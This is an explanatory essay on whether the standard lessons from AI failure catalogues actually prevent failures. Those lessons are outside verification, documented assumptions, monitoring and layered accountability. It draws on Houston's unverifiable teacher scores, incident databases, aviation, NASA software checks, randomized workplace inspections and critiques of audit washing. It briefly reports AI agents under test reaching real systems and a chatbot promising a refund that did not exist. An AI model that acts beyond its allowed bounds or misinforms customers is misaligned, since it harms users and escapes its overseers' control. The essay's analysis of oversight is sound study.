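# Do the lessons drawn from AI failures prevent new ones? Independent verification, explicit assumptions, monitoring and layered accountability

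## The failure catalogues, what they recommend, and what would count as proof

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system harmed someone or nearly did. In one, a school district pushed out teachers over a score nobody could check. In another, an airline's chatbot promised a customer a refund the airline did not offer. Researchers, journalists and public bodies collect incidents into failure catalogues and sort them by type, and many add advice on how to avoid the next one. A catalogue's entries can be single incidents or general kinds of failure.

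*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) states the hope behind this work, which is that a good scheme for sorting past failures would make it easier to choose a response to later ones, and that developers could reduce the number of new failures by adding targeted risk assessments.

Later catalogues have converged on much the same advice. They recommend that a third party, meaning a body that neither built the system nor deploys it, check that it works. They also recommend writing down the assumptions behind the system, monitoring its effects on people after release, and layered accountability, which means dividing the duty to check the system and answer for it among staff, management, the board, outside bodies and courts. But the catalogues contain little evidence that any of this prevents failures, because of the way they are compiled.

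### How a failure becomes a lesson

*AI Fails* (Rotner, Hodge and Danley, 2020) describes 20 kinds of failure and draws 16 lessons from them. Its three authors were on the staff of MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government. A typical entry describes the failure, gives a few real cases, explains why it happens, and lists lessons that could apply. The paper counts older and simpler automation as AI, so it can draw on decades of research in aviation and the military. It also recommends that developers put a system's impact on people ahead of its accuracy or efficiency when they judge it.

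The twelfth failure in MITRE's catalogue, "Government Dependence on Black Box Vendors", concerns public agencies that buy a product whose workings the seller keeps secret. One of its two cases is the Houston Independent School District, which the catalogue covers in two sentences. The court record is much more detailed.

From the 2011–12 school year, Houston rated its teachers partly by "value added", a statistical estimate of how much a teacher contributes to pupils' test results. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a proprietary product called EVAAS. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the method compared the test-score growth of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for that grade or course. Dividing the score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, gave an index that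 placed the teacher in one of five bands. An index below −2 meant "well below" average growth. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Over the three school years from 2011 to 2014, it "exited" 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of them.

Nobody outside SAS could check the numbers. SAS treated its code as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers. The district admitted that it neither verified or audited the scores nor hired a contractor to do so. (An audit is a structured check against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion.) An expert for the teachers, who had far more access to the code than any teacher would get, tried to reproduce the scores and failed. The district acknowledged that mistakes could happen, but told teachers, in effect, that it would not promptly correct a score even after someone had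 found a mistake in it.

In a footnote, the court distinguished between what engineers call verification and validation. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, in this case whether SAS computed the score correctly by its own method, from the right pupils' results, on properly tested software. Validation means checking whether the system does what people need in the place where they use it, which in Houston meant whether the score measured good teaching at all. An outside check of the arithmetic alone would never reveal that a perfectly computed score measured the wrong thing.

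Rotner and colleagues attach 11 of their 16 lessons to this failure. Lesson 15 calls for "objective, third-party verification and validation". Evaluators would examine a system's whole life: where the training data came from, the model's goal and measure of success, where its makers did and did not mean people to use it, and who comes to depend on it after each update. Rotner and colleagues compare the result to Energy Star, the US label for energy-efficient products. They concede that in 2020 no such certified standard existed for AI and companies had no incentive to seek one, so they suggest that government create the demand by refusing to buy unchecked products. Houston could have begun by requiring such a check in its purchase contract. The proposed evaluators include federally funded research centres, and MITRE runs centres of this kind. Its possible interest in the recommendation is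 a small reason to seek evidence from other sources.

Lesson 9 is "Make Our Assumptions Explicit". An explicit assumption is a written statement of a condition that must hold for the system to work as intended. The lesson gives the example of a hypothetical program that learns to classify irises from daytime photographs of North American flowers. A European who uses it without knowing this will trust its answers too much. The lesson recommends standard templates, such as the model card (a short document giving a model's intended uses, test results and limits), and repeated conversations with the people who will use the system or live with its effects. A safety case takes the same idea further by presenting a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In Houston, one assumption worth writing down was that the method treats all classes alike. Teachers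 disputed this, claiming that the method put those who taught English-language learners or high-achieving pupils at risk of lower scores, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*.

Lesson 13 combines layered accountability with post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting evidence of a system's behaviour and effects after release. Rotner and colleagues want organisations to set baseline criteria for performance and risk at the start of a project, monitor the system continuously, fix problems promptly, and make a team responsible for hearing from the people the system affects. They also want organisations to experiment with forms of accountability. Their example is a Microsoft committee through which staff could raise concerns with senior leaders, though they say the effects of such experiments "are still being assessed".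 Under this lesson, someone in Houston would have counted how many teachers lost their jobs over a low score, checked a sample of scores for errors, and had the power to order a recalculation.

The lessons are only loosely matched to the failures. Eleven lessons apply to Houston, 14 to the entry on testing unfinished systems on the public, and 13 to the entry on unclear explanations. Lessons 13 and 15 appear under every failure from 9 to 13. Advice that suits almost any failure may well be good, but these matches don't show which measure would have stopped which failure, or whether one measure would have been enough.

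A lawsuit ended the practice in Houston. Rotner and colleagues write that the union won it, which slightly oversimplifies the outcome. The court let the case continue in May 2017, and the two sides settled in October. The district paid $237,000 in legal fees, Loewus reported, and agreed to stop using "unverifiable" scores as a basis for dismissal; it had already dropped SAS in 2016. A press release from the American Federation of Teachers carried the view that the settlement ended value-added dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standards. The lawsuit, the outermost layer of accountability, therefore changed what the district could do. Nobody outside SAS could recompute the scores, so it remains unknown how many teachers lost their jobs through an error and how much harm the lawsuit averted.

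### The same advice from other catalogues

For *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues started with more than 800 cases in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted them into tasks that no system could do, engineering mistakes, failures that surface only after deployment, and false claims about what a product can do. They object that much debate about AI ethics assumes the products work.

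In one of their cases, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for cheats among people who had taken English tests for UK visas, and it classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office had no expertise to validate the results and at that stage sought no expert opinion, yet it started cancelling visas. In another case, the company Epic had supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers later validated the model externally, meaning they tested it on data from places or people that the developers had not used, and found that its risk estimates fitted other hospitals poorly.

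Raji and colleagues first propose legal remedies, since consumer protection, product liability and warranty rules already deal with goods that do not work. They then discuss what organisations can do, though they call self-regulation "far from adequate", in part because companies rarely publish the results of internal audits.

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) starts from recommended measures. The group, centred on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), extracted 831 distinct measures from 13 frameworks published between 2023 and 2025 and sorted them into 23 subcategories. Most of the frameworks address frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A side-by-side comparison clearly shows the overlap with the two older catalogues.

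| Measure | Rotner and colleagues | Raji and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside verification | Lesson 15 | Product certification; audits, mostly internal | Testing and auditing, internal or external: 127 measures in 12 frameworks. Third-party access: 19 in 7 |
| Explicit assumptions | Lesson 9 | Documentation as part of internal audit | System documentation: 37 in 10 |
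| Monitoring after release | Lesson 13 | Tools for continuous monitoring | Post-deployment monitoring: 50 in 9 |
| Layered accountability | Lesson 13 | Consumer and liability law; performance terms in procurement | Board structure and oversight: 35 in 8 |

Testing and auditing is the largest of the 23 subcategories. Saeri and colleagues warn that a high count does not make a measure important or show that anyone has adopted it, and they state that their taxonomy does not evaluate effectiveness, cost or how measures interact. Yet they define a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, and they included only items that met this definition. Readers who take the label literally could think that all 831 mitigations are known to work, when inclusion shows only that someone has recommended them.

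The pattern also holds for newer systems. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) draws on incidents in which AI agents under test at three companies reached real systems, and recommends verifying assumed boundaries, validating independently and monitoring continuously. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) examines whether such frameworks lead to actual measurement or "stop at the catalog". It concludes that the MIT AI Risk Repository, which gathers risks from 74 frameworks, is a good map but does not show how to measure any single risk.

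This agreement perhaps counts for something, because people with different training keep finding the same advice plausible. But they often look at the same cases, and two catalogues that draw a lesson from the same failure don't independently confirm it. Rotner and colleagues and Raji and colleagues, for example, both use the English-test affair and IBM's attempt to bring its Watson system into cancer care.

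### What happened after the incidents

Besides AIAAIC, two other large collections of incidents are widely used. The AI Incident Database (AIID) gathers reports of real failures under numbered entries, modelled on public lists of software vulnerabilities and aviation accidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI Incidents Monitor that collects incidents and hazards from news worldwide in near real time. The three define an incident differently. Because they record events, they show more about what people did after a failure than about what people recommend.

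Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used all three to study those reactions. They collected 9,705 entries: 1,200 from AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD monitor. They used one news article per entry and did not remove duplicates across databases. A language model read each article and listed the actions reportedly taken after the incident. It found none in 2,803 entries, and a formatting error lost nine more. The model assigned each of the remaining 6,893 entries up to five of 32 types of response.

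| Response reported | AIID (1,127 entries) | AIAAIC (1,218) | OECD monitor (4,548) | All (6,893) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation of the incident | 482 (43%) | 399 (33%) | 1,369 (30%) | 2,250 (33%) |
| Reporting of the incident | 474 (42%) | 362 (30%) | 1,327 (29%) | 2,163 (31%) |
| Action by courts or police | 253 (22%) | 269 (22%) | 1,113 (24%) | 1,635 (24%) |

Investigating and reporting come first and second in all three databases. The broad category of incident response and recovery comes third in AIID and AIAAIC, while regulators come third in the OECD monitor, with 1,209 entries. Only 288 entries record open denial or refusal to act, though the authors think this is an underestimate because silence seldom leads to an article.

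The labels describe the articles reasonably well. Of 375 extracted statements checked, 86.7% were faithful to the source. On a sample of 300 entries, the model agreed with each of two human annotators more often than they agreed with each other, so people find the types hard to tell apart too.

The data collected by Popchanovska and colleagues record which responses the press reported, "not whether those responses reduced harm, prevented recurrence, or improved recovery". They also don't establish that anyone carried out a response, because an announced plan gets the same label as a finished repair. For example, after errors came to light in articles written by an AI tool, the news site CNET told its staff in January that it would stop using AI to generate articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again. Another entry, about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely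 described as a murderer, is mislabelled. The model that labelled the articles recorded a restriction on the system, but the restriction mentioned in the article was Apple's suspension of an unrelated news-summary tool.

### Why records of failure cannot show what prevents failure

Even with better labels, a catalogue would have a deeper problem, because it leaves out the systems that did not fail. Suppose that 80 of 100 failed systems had never had an outside audit. To tell whether audits helped, we also need to know how common audits were among all systems in use. If 800 of 1,000 systems had no audit, then 80 of the 800 unaudited systems failed and so did 20 of the 200 audited ones. The failure rate is 10% in both groups, so the audits made no visible difference. The catalogue gives only the numbers of failures, not the group totals needed to calculate these rates. Even with the totals,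 we would have to ask whether the companies that pay for audits were more careful to begin with.

Catalogues also lack a measure of use. None of the fields that Popchanovska and colleagues list for the three databases gives the amount of use. Suppose recorded incidents rise from 100 in one year to 150 in the next while use of AI triples. If the first year's use counts as one unit, incidents per unit fall from 100 to 150 ÷ 3 = 50, so the rate halves even though the count rises by half. Growth on this scale is plausible. Saeri and colleagues cite a survey in which the share of organisations using AI in at least one business function rose from 20% in 2017 to 80% in 2024.

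The catalogues also depend on the press. In the AI Incident Database, a report on the Houston case reproduces an article from Courthouse News, a legal news service, which covered the story because of a lawsuit. A district that used the same software but had no union willing to sue would probably not appear in the database. Popchanovska and colleagues expect their data to overstate lawsuits and fines and to understate engineering fixes, which companies make privately. Prevented failures are the least likely to make the news, but a test of prevention needs to count them.

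Because of this dependence, the number of recorded incidents can rise even when safety measures work. A company that starts to monitor its system properly will find incidents it used to miss, and a law that obliges companies to report incidents will add entries to the databases whether or not anything has become more dangerous. The count can also fall because reporters have lost interest.

The catalogues are still useful because they show that a kind of failure can happen, often with enough detail to suggest a cause. They are also a good source of hypotheses about prevention, but testing those hypotheses requires other data.

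### The evidence ladder

People who say that a safety measure "works" may mean any of four results: the measure was adopted, it found a fault, the fault was fixed, or harm was reduced. These are the rungs of the evidence ladder, and much confusion comes from treating one as proof of the next. Suppose a school district hires an outside auditor to check a teacher-scoring system like Houston's. The district has adopted the measure. If the auditor discovers that the software matched some teachers with the wrong pupils, the audit has found a fault. The vendor fixes the fault by correcting the match and recalculating the scores. Harm is reduced if fewer teachers then lose their jobs by mistake, which is the purpose of the audit.

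Some of the benefit is lost between each rung and the next. Suppose a system has 100 faults. A check finds 40 of them and the developers fix half of those, leaving 80. An auditor could truthfully advertise 40 discoveries even though four-fifths of the faults remain. If the 100 faults are instead spread evenly over many organisations and only half of those adopt the check, the number removed drops from 20 to 10. The share of faults removed is the product of the three rates, 0.5 (adopted) × 0.4 (found) × 0.5 (fixed) = 0.1.

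Fixing 20 of 100 faults cuts harm by 20% only if all the faults are equally harmful, which they seldom are. Suppose five of the 100 cause half the harm and the other 95 share the rest equally, at about 0.53% each. If the 20 repairs include all five of the most harmful faults, harm falls by 50% plus 15 × 0.53%, or about 58%. If they include none of the five, it falls by about 10.5%. An audit report of 40 faults found and 20 fixed is consistent with either outcome. The reduction is smaller still if a repair introduces a new fault, or if people rely more on a system because someone has checked it.

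Most of what the catalogues contain is near the bottom of this ladder. The 831 measures in Saeri and colleagues' catalogue are recommendations, one step below adoption. The responses that Popchanovska and colleagues classified are at best adoptions, and some were only promised. Houston's settlement was a legally binding adoption.

Each rung needs its own kind of evidence. Contracts, published documents and surveys can show adoption. Measuring the share of faults a check finds requires knowing how many there were, which usually means planting faults or comparing several independent checks of the same system. Confirming a repair requires testing the system again afterwards. Showing that a measure reduces harm requires comparing how many people are harmed, relative to the amount of use, with and without it. The best way to do this is to assign the measure at random. Where that isn't possible,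 the next best is to compare similar organisations of which only some had to adopt the measure, or the same organisations before and after a rule took effect.

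## The case that outside checks and clear responsibility prevent failures

People who expect outside checks and clear responsibility to prevent AI failures argue that problems arise when developers judge their own work, and they cite the record of older industries that brought in outsiders.

### Why developers should not have the last word

Developers who build a system together tend to share assumptions and therefore to miss the same faults. Rotner and colleagues trace these assumptions to the developers' own, often unconscious, values and argue that no homogeneous group can reflect the priorities of everyone who might use the product. They want outside evaluators to come from a range of academic fields and to represent the communities the system affects. In Houston, such an evaluator might have asked at the start whether the score was fair to teachers of English-language learners.

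Money can also bias a developer's judgement. A team that has promised a product by spring has a reason to interpret a doubtful test result favourably. Research on airlines gives this idea some support. *Analyzing aviation safety* (Oster, Strong and Zorn, 2013) describes a 2011 analysis in which Madsen found that accidents and incidents were most likely at airlines close to their profit targets, where a small saving on safety can decide whether the target is met. But earlier studies of profit and safety had disagreed, and Madsen did not show how the airlines had reduced their safety efforts.

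Customers can't easily correct this, because they can't see how safe a product is. Oster and colleagues cite one explanation for why airlines rarely compete on safety, which is that they struggle to show passengers the difference, and passengers won't pay for an improvement they don't perceive. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic models has much the same trouble telling which is safer. The developer who spent more on testing then has higher costs and no extra sales.

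Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, propose that developers make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can show to be likely or unlikely. "Our translation service deletes users' documents within a day" is such a claim, unlike "we take privacy seriously". Third-party auditors would get secure access to the trade secrets needed to check these claims. Brundage and colleagues argue that passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the technology, norms, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, not because of its advertising about safety. Checks could also help developers, since a company that can verify that its rivals follow good practice is under less pressure to cut corners. Brundage and colleagues see private audits as complementing government regulation, not replacing it. In 2026, Raftari similarly called for independent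 validation.

An outside check changes behaviour only if failing it has consequences. Suppose that skipping a round of tests saves a developer $1 million and that an outside checker has a one in five chance of noticing. The developer loses money on average by skipping the tests only if the penalty is more than $5 million, since 0.2 × $5 million = $1 million. The penalty could be a fine, a lost contract or a forced withdrawal. Rotner and colleagues make a similar point about staff and organisations, writing that when their accountability is tied to a plan for monitoring the system's impact, "we get more responsible outcomes".

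The argument is plausible, but it assumes that the auditor doesn't share the developer's weaknesses. An auditor with the same training may have the same blind spots, and one whom the developer chooses and pays may feel the same commercial pressure. Researchers tested the second problem in an experiment with auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### US airlines after 1997

Commercial aviation is advocates' favorite example. From July 1994 to January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. In February 1997, a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. That year, the industry and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in the work, described its methods in AeroSafety World (2007), a magazine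 of the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation.

CAST's first team studied crashes in which pilots flew an aircraft under their control into the ground. It set out the sequence of events in ten well-documented accident reports and identified what people had done wrong or failed to do. It then derived 106 possible measures and scored each for effectiveness. Another team assessed whether each measure was technically possible, affordable and quick enough to introduce, and reduced the list to eight projects. Every project had a plan setting out who would do what, by when and at what cost. By October 2007 CAST had developed 65 projects on various kinds of accident, and its members had completed 40.

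CAST's analysts estimated that this work had cut the risk of fatal accidents by 73%. They weighted past accidents by severity, judged how much each project would have reduced the risk of each accident, and tracked which projects members had carried out. The figure is therefore an estimate of what the projects should achieve, made by the organisation that chose them. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports a larger fall in fatality risk, 83% from 1998 to 2008, and credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". AVweb's *Airlines Show Dramatic Safety Improvement* cites a *New York Times* figure that the accident rate fell 65% over ten years. The measures differ, but flying clearly became much safer.

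Better aircraft may explain much of this. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) reports that, worldwide over the ten years to 2025, jets with electronic cockpit displays and navigation computers had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights. The newest generation, whose flight computers stop pilots from pushing the aircraft beyond safe limits, had 0.04. Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of the newest generation's flights in 2025, and newer jets may also belong to richer and more careful airlines. Still, the gap is wide enough for replacing old jets to matter a great deal. If old jets had 1.0 fatal accidents per million flights and new ones 0.2, reducing the old jets' share of flights from 40% to 10% would lower the overall rate from 0.52 to 0.28, or by 46%, even if airlines changed nothing else.

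The timing is more favourable to CAST. The US fatal accident rate had levelled off in the early 1990s after decades of decline, according to ISHN's *Workplaces can learn from commercial aviation*. Airlines were already flying the newer generations of aircraft by then, so fleet renewal alone doesn't readily explain why the decline resumed. Luck may be part of the answer, because an unusually bad run of crashes tends to be followed by a better one whatever anyone does. The effects of CAST and fleet renewal also can't be fully separated, because ground-proximity warning devices are aircraft technology and CAST's projects included installing equipment that makes crews more aware of where they are. CAST probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody has established how much.

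Manufacturers, airlines and unions sit on the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) beside the regulator, the FAA, so its record is better evidence for clear responsibility than for outside checks. Each member sends a senior official with the authority to commit the organisation to specific actions. Participation is voluntary, but FAA inspectors follow up when an airline has not assessed a risk that CAST identified. The agency can revoke an airline's right to operate, though this threat is mostly implicit. Since the late 1990s, pilots, mechanics and controllers have been able to report their own mistakes without punishment, and this has helped. Their reports showed, for example, that ground-proximity warnings sometimes sounded when there was no danger and that pilots were learning to ignore them. CAST developed two measures in response, and reports of false warnings fell.

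### NASA's software checkers

At NASA, a separate team checks software that others have written, a practice called independent verification and validation (IV&V) that is closer to what the AI catalogues recommend. NASA's programme goes back to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and its crew of seven in 1986. The cause was a failed seal in a booster rocket, not software, but the presidential commission that investigated the accident recommended an independent centre to review software for critical missions, according to SpaceNews. Congress appropriated $12.4 million for it in 1991. NASA dates the programme to 1993 and also credits recommendations by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. A council committee was then reviewing the shuttle's flight software. In *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), it complained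 of a "parochial attitude, wherein every organization looks out for its own interests", and hoped that the organisations did not approach the software itself this way.

The checkers have found serious faults, including a flaw on one shuttle mission in software meant to restart the craft after a power failure. The flaw could have disabled the heat protection, according to documents that the centre gave to SpaceNews. This shows that an outside team can catch something important, but not how often it does so or whether NASA's own developers would have caught the flaw later.

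Comparative studies of independent verification and validation (IV&V) have produced mixed results. NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory tried it on two medium-sized flight software projects and compared them with two similar past projects for productivity, reliability and ease of maintenance. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation* reports that IV&V neither helped the process nor improved the product. In a Virginia Tech study, two groups built a system from the same requirements, one of them with an IV&V team, and the researchers recorded when each group found its faults and how long it took to remove them. The results, reported in *Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection* (1996), favoured IV&V. Both studies covered so few projects that a difference in skill between the teams could hide an effect of IV&V or be mistaken for one.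 *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness* (Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues, 1997) examined whether IV&V was worth its cost for software that the shuttle used on launch day.

These evaluations measured faults, repair times, product quality and cost. Such results are stronger evidence than compliance alone, but weaker than a reduction in harm. NASA also had trouble with compliance. An audit published by SpaceRef recommended that the agency's chief engineer make sure projects followed NASA's policy on independent verification and validation (IV&V).

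### Workplace inspections chosen by lot

The best evidence that outside checks reduce harm comes from factories and other workplaces in California. From 1996 to 2006 the state's safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Regulators normally inspect after an accident or a complaint, which makes the effect of inspections hard to measure. Inspections can look useless because these workplaces often have high injury rates, or effective because the rates usually drop after a bad year even without an inspection.

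*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 that had been eligible but not chosen. Each inspected firm was paired with one in the same industry and region, and with the closest in number of employees where there was a choice. The study then compared changes over time. If injuries fell from ten to eight a year at an inspected firm and from ten to nine at its counterpart, the inspection would count as preventing one injury, not two.

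They counted injuries using workers' compensation claims because firms' own injury logs would have been misleading. Inspectors often order a firm to keep better records, so an inspection can raise the number of recorded injuries even as the workplace gets safer.

Government safety inspections reduced injuries at inspected firms by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%. The decline lasted at least five years, the longest period the study covered. In testimony to Congress titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) estimated that one inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000, though most of that is an insurer's rough estimate of indirect costs such as lost production.

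The study found no sign that inspections hurt business. Of the inspected firms, 4.4% closed, against 5.6% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Employment was an estimated 2.7% higher after inspection, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5% to 5.8%, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. Sales were an estimated 0.2% higher, but this estimate is much less certain. Its interval, from −8.4% to 8.8%, includes both a serious loss and an equally large gain.

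One weakness is that the comparison group was not chosen at random. Cal/OSHA drew the inspected firms at random from a list, but the researchers did not have that list and had to find similar firms themselves. A Department of Labor review therefore rated the causal evidence "moderate", though it noted that injury trends in the two groups had been similar before the inspections. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) largely answers this objection, because it used a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random among very hazardous workplaces. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. The same researchers found nearly the same effect in a different programme, which makes a fluke unlikely.

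Outside inspectors with legal authority can therefore reduce harm as well as find faults. The effect is worthwhile, but about nine in ten injuries still happened. The California study doesn't show whether firms improved because they corrected violations, learned from the inspector or paid more attention to safety. It also leaves out firms that became safer because they feared a visit, so the full effect of having inspectors could be larger.

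Levine warned against drawing similar conclusions from voluntary schemes. Members of a federal programme for exemplary employers have injury rates far below their industry average, but a low rate is a condition of membership. If the AI companies that volunteer for audits already have good safety records, comparing them with other companies will likewise make the audits look more effective than they are.

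### What AI shares with these industries

| Condition | US airlines | California workplaces | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable designs | Aircraft types fly for decades | Workplaces vary, but many hazards are familiar | Developers update data and models constantly |
| Investigated accidents | Officials investigate major crashes | Inspectors often follow up accidents and complaints | The public record depends heavily on the press and lawsuits |
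| Counted exposure | Flights and passengers | Employees and payroll | The main incident databases do not record use |
| Power to stop or fine | The FAA can revoke the right to operate | The regulator can impose penalties | Depends on the country and the use |

Aviation's approach is hard to copy because AI designs aren't stable. Even with 35 million flights a year, fatal accidents are so rare that Airbus averages its rates over ten years to see a trend. An AI model may be obsolete long before anyone has ten years of data on it. Rotner and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty when they write that AI decisions "aren't static". Certifying last month's version of a model may provide little evidence about this month's version.

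Workplace inspections suggest that this obstacle can be overcome. The 409 firms all differed, and machinery and staff change, yet an inspection still reduced injuries for years. Inspectors, however, had established rules and knew what a dangerous workplace looks like. AI auditors had much less guidance in 2020, when Brundage and colleagues wrote that the field had no established techniques for auditing AI, though they thought it could borrow methods from other safety-critical industries.

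Regulators and courts already have authority over some uses of AI. Brundage and colleagues point to the European Union's data protection law, which penalises companies that mishandle personal data. Courts can also intervene, as one did in Houston. Rotner and colleagues would extend the auditing powers of agencies that already oversee fields such as health care and defence, so that people who know hospitals would oversee the AI used in them. This plan suits general-purpose models less well because people use them in many fields, and proposals to audit frontier developers are meant to fill that gap.

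Advocates can fairly reply that the older industries also lacked these conditions at first. People built them, often after a disaster. CAST had to assemble its own baseline of accidents and write its own handbook for analysing them. NASA's programme began seven years after *Challenger*. In 2015 the FAA told airlines to set up formal safety management systems, each with a named executive accountable for it, and all 70 had done so by the March 2018 deadline. None of this required a scientific breakthrough. Measuring how much people use AI systems should be easier than counting flights was, because the companies that run them can log every request.

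Institutions can also operate for decades before anyone knows whether they work. Levine complained that there was still little rigorous evidence about US workplace safety enforcement 40 years after it began. His study was possible only because Cal/OSHA had randomly selected workplaces for inspection. A regulator that inspected a random sample of AI systems, and counted harm the same way in inspected and uninspected systems, could learn much sooner whether its inspections work.

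## The case that the measures turn into paperwork

California's inspectors visited workplaces and could penalise the firms that ran them. Sceptics doubt that checks on AI will work this way. They expect organisations to write whatever documents auditors ask for, auditors to approve them, and the work itself to stay the same.

### How a check becomes a form

The argument predates the debate about AI. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics (LSE), made it in *The Audit Society*, a book about the spread of auditing from company accounts into much of public life. According to LSE, Power found that governments had moved from direct control towards regulators and organisations' own controls. An outsider can't watch every class or operation, so the auditor examines the organisation's system for checking itself. The organisation then introduces records and numerical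 targets to give the auditor something to examine, and staff start working to the targets. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) quotes Power's description of an audit as "an active process of making things auditable".

Suppose a law requires a bank to keep its loan-scoring software under "appropriate human oversight". The phrase is vague, so the bank interprets it by writing a policy that an employee must review every refusal. The employees have hundreds of cases to get through, so they tick the boxes without reading the files. The auditor confirms that the policy exists, that a manager signed it and that every refusal has a ticked box. The bank passes its audit, but the applicants whom the software wrongly refuses are no better off.

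The bank has a financial incentive to write a review policy without doing proper reviews. If the software refuses 1,000 people a week and a proper review takes ten minutes, the reviews take about 167 hours a week, or the work of about four full-time employees. Writing the policy takes a day. An auditor who looks only at the paperwork will approve the bank whether or not it hires those employees.

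Verma and colleagues describe conditions in AI that could turn these measures into paperwork. Nobody clearly specifies or rigorously enforces what developers must document, and developers often treat documentation as an optional chore. The European Union's AI Act requires explainability but gives no specific guidance on how to achieve it for an audit. The outside bodies that assess some high-risk systems under the Act examine technical documentation, but they can also test the systems.

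Management standards have the same weakness. ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, requires a firm to set up procedures, objectives and reviews, but does not cap its pollution. A certified firm may follow the procedures daily, or it may just tidy its files before each audit, which is known as symbolic adoption. Safety cases can also turn into paperwork, as the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft did before a fatal fire in 2006.

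An average over all certified firms hides differences in how much they use the standard. Suppose a quarter of the firms use it daily and cut their pollution by 12%, while the rest change nothing. If all the firms began with equal pollution, the average cut is 3%. That figure is low because most firms hardly use the standard, but it could be mistaken for evidence that the standard hardly works. Comparing the daily users with the rest would help, but firms keen enough to use the standard daily might have cut their pollution without it.

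In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power also asks why auditing keeps expanding even though academics and practitioners criticise it. The usual answer is that an audit makes an organisation look legitimate whatever else it achieves. Power adds that keeping an audit trail shapes the attitudes of the people who keep it. This is a plausible account of how records can displace work, but not of how often they do.

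### When an audit protects the company

Goodman and Trehu (2022) apply the argument to AI in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*. Audit washing means using an audit to appear accountable without being so. They argue that mandatory audits will not reduce harm as hoped while the word "audit" is ambiguous and standards are inadequate. One company could use the word for a month of tests on a live system and another for a consultant's reading of its policies. Customers would have trouble telling the two apart.

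Such an audit might be worse than none. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva discuss many proposals for outside assessment, including some that would have independent organisations certify AI models. They warn that a badly built assessment system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". They cite New York City's law on auditing hiring software, which appears too narrow to have changed what employers do.

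A certificate could protect a company from blame for a failure the assessor never tested for. Suppose an assessor certifies that a chatbot resists hackers, and the chatbot then gives a user dangerous medical advice. The company can truthfully tell reporters that an independent body approved its product. If the law also shielded certified companies from lawsuits, the user would lose the layer of accountability that ended the dismissals in Houston.

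Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, asked which audits lead to consequences. They reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with selected work by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms and consultants. They counted an assessment as an audit if it aimed at accountability and the auditors worked separately from the system's engineers. Some of these auditors worked for the company that built the system. They conclude that only some of the audits achieved the accountability the auditors wanted. Among academic audits of products, models and algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts mentioned some form of "bias" and only 14% mentioned "accountability". Academics mostly aimed to publish and rarely demanded specific changes.

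Audits had the clearest consequences when auditors named a system publicly or could apply pressure. Foxglove, a non-profit law firm for people harmed by technology, helped reverse the algorithm that graded British school-leavers' A-levels and halt one that the Home Office used to sort visa applications. Regulators can impose fines, as the UK Information Commissioner's Office did when TikTok misused children's data, an example that *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) takes from the review. The effects of audits by consultants hired by companies were mostly unclear or unstated, and one commercial law firm markets much of its audit work as "privileged and confidential".

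That secrecy makes the comparison lopsided, because a confidential audit may lead to a repair that nobody outside the company hears about, while campaigners have good reason to publicise their victories. Birhane and colleagues also chose the non-academic cases as examples, so their review can't provide a success rate for each kind of auditor. It does support the sceptics' narrower point that the public usually can't tell whether a company's private audit changed anything.

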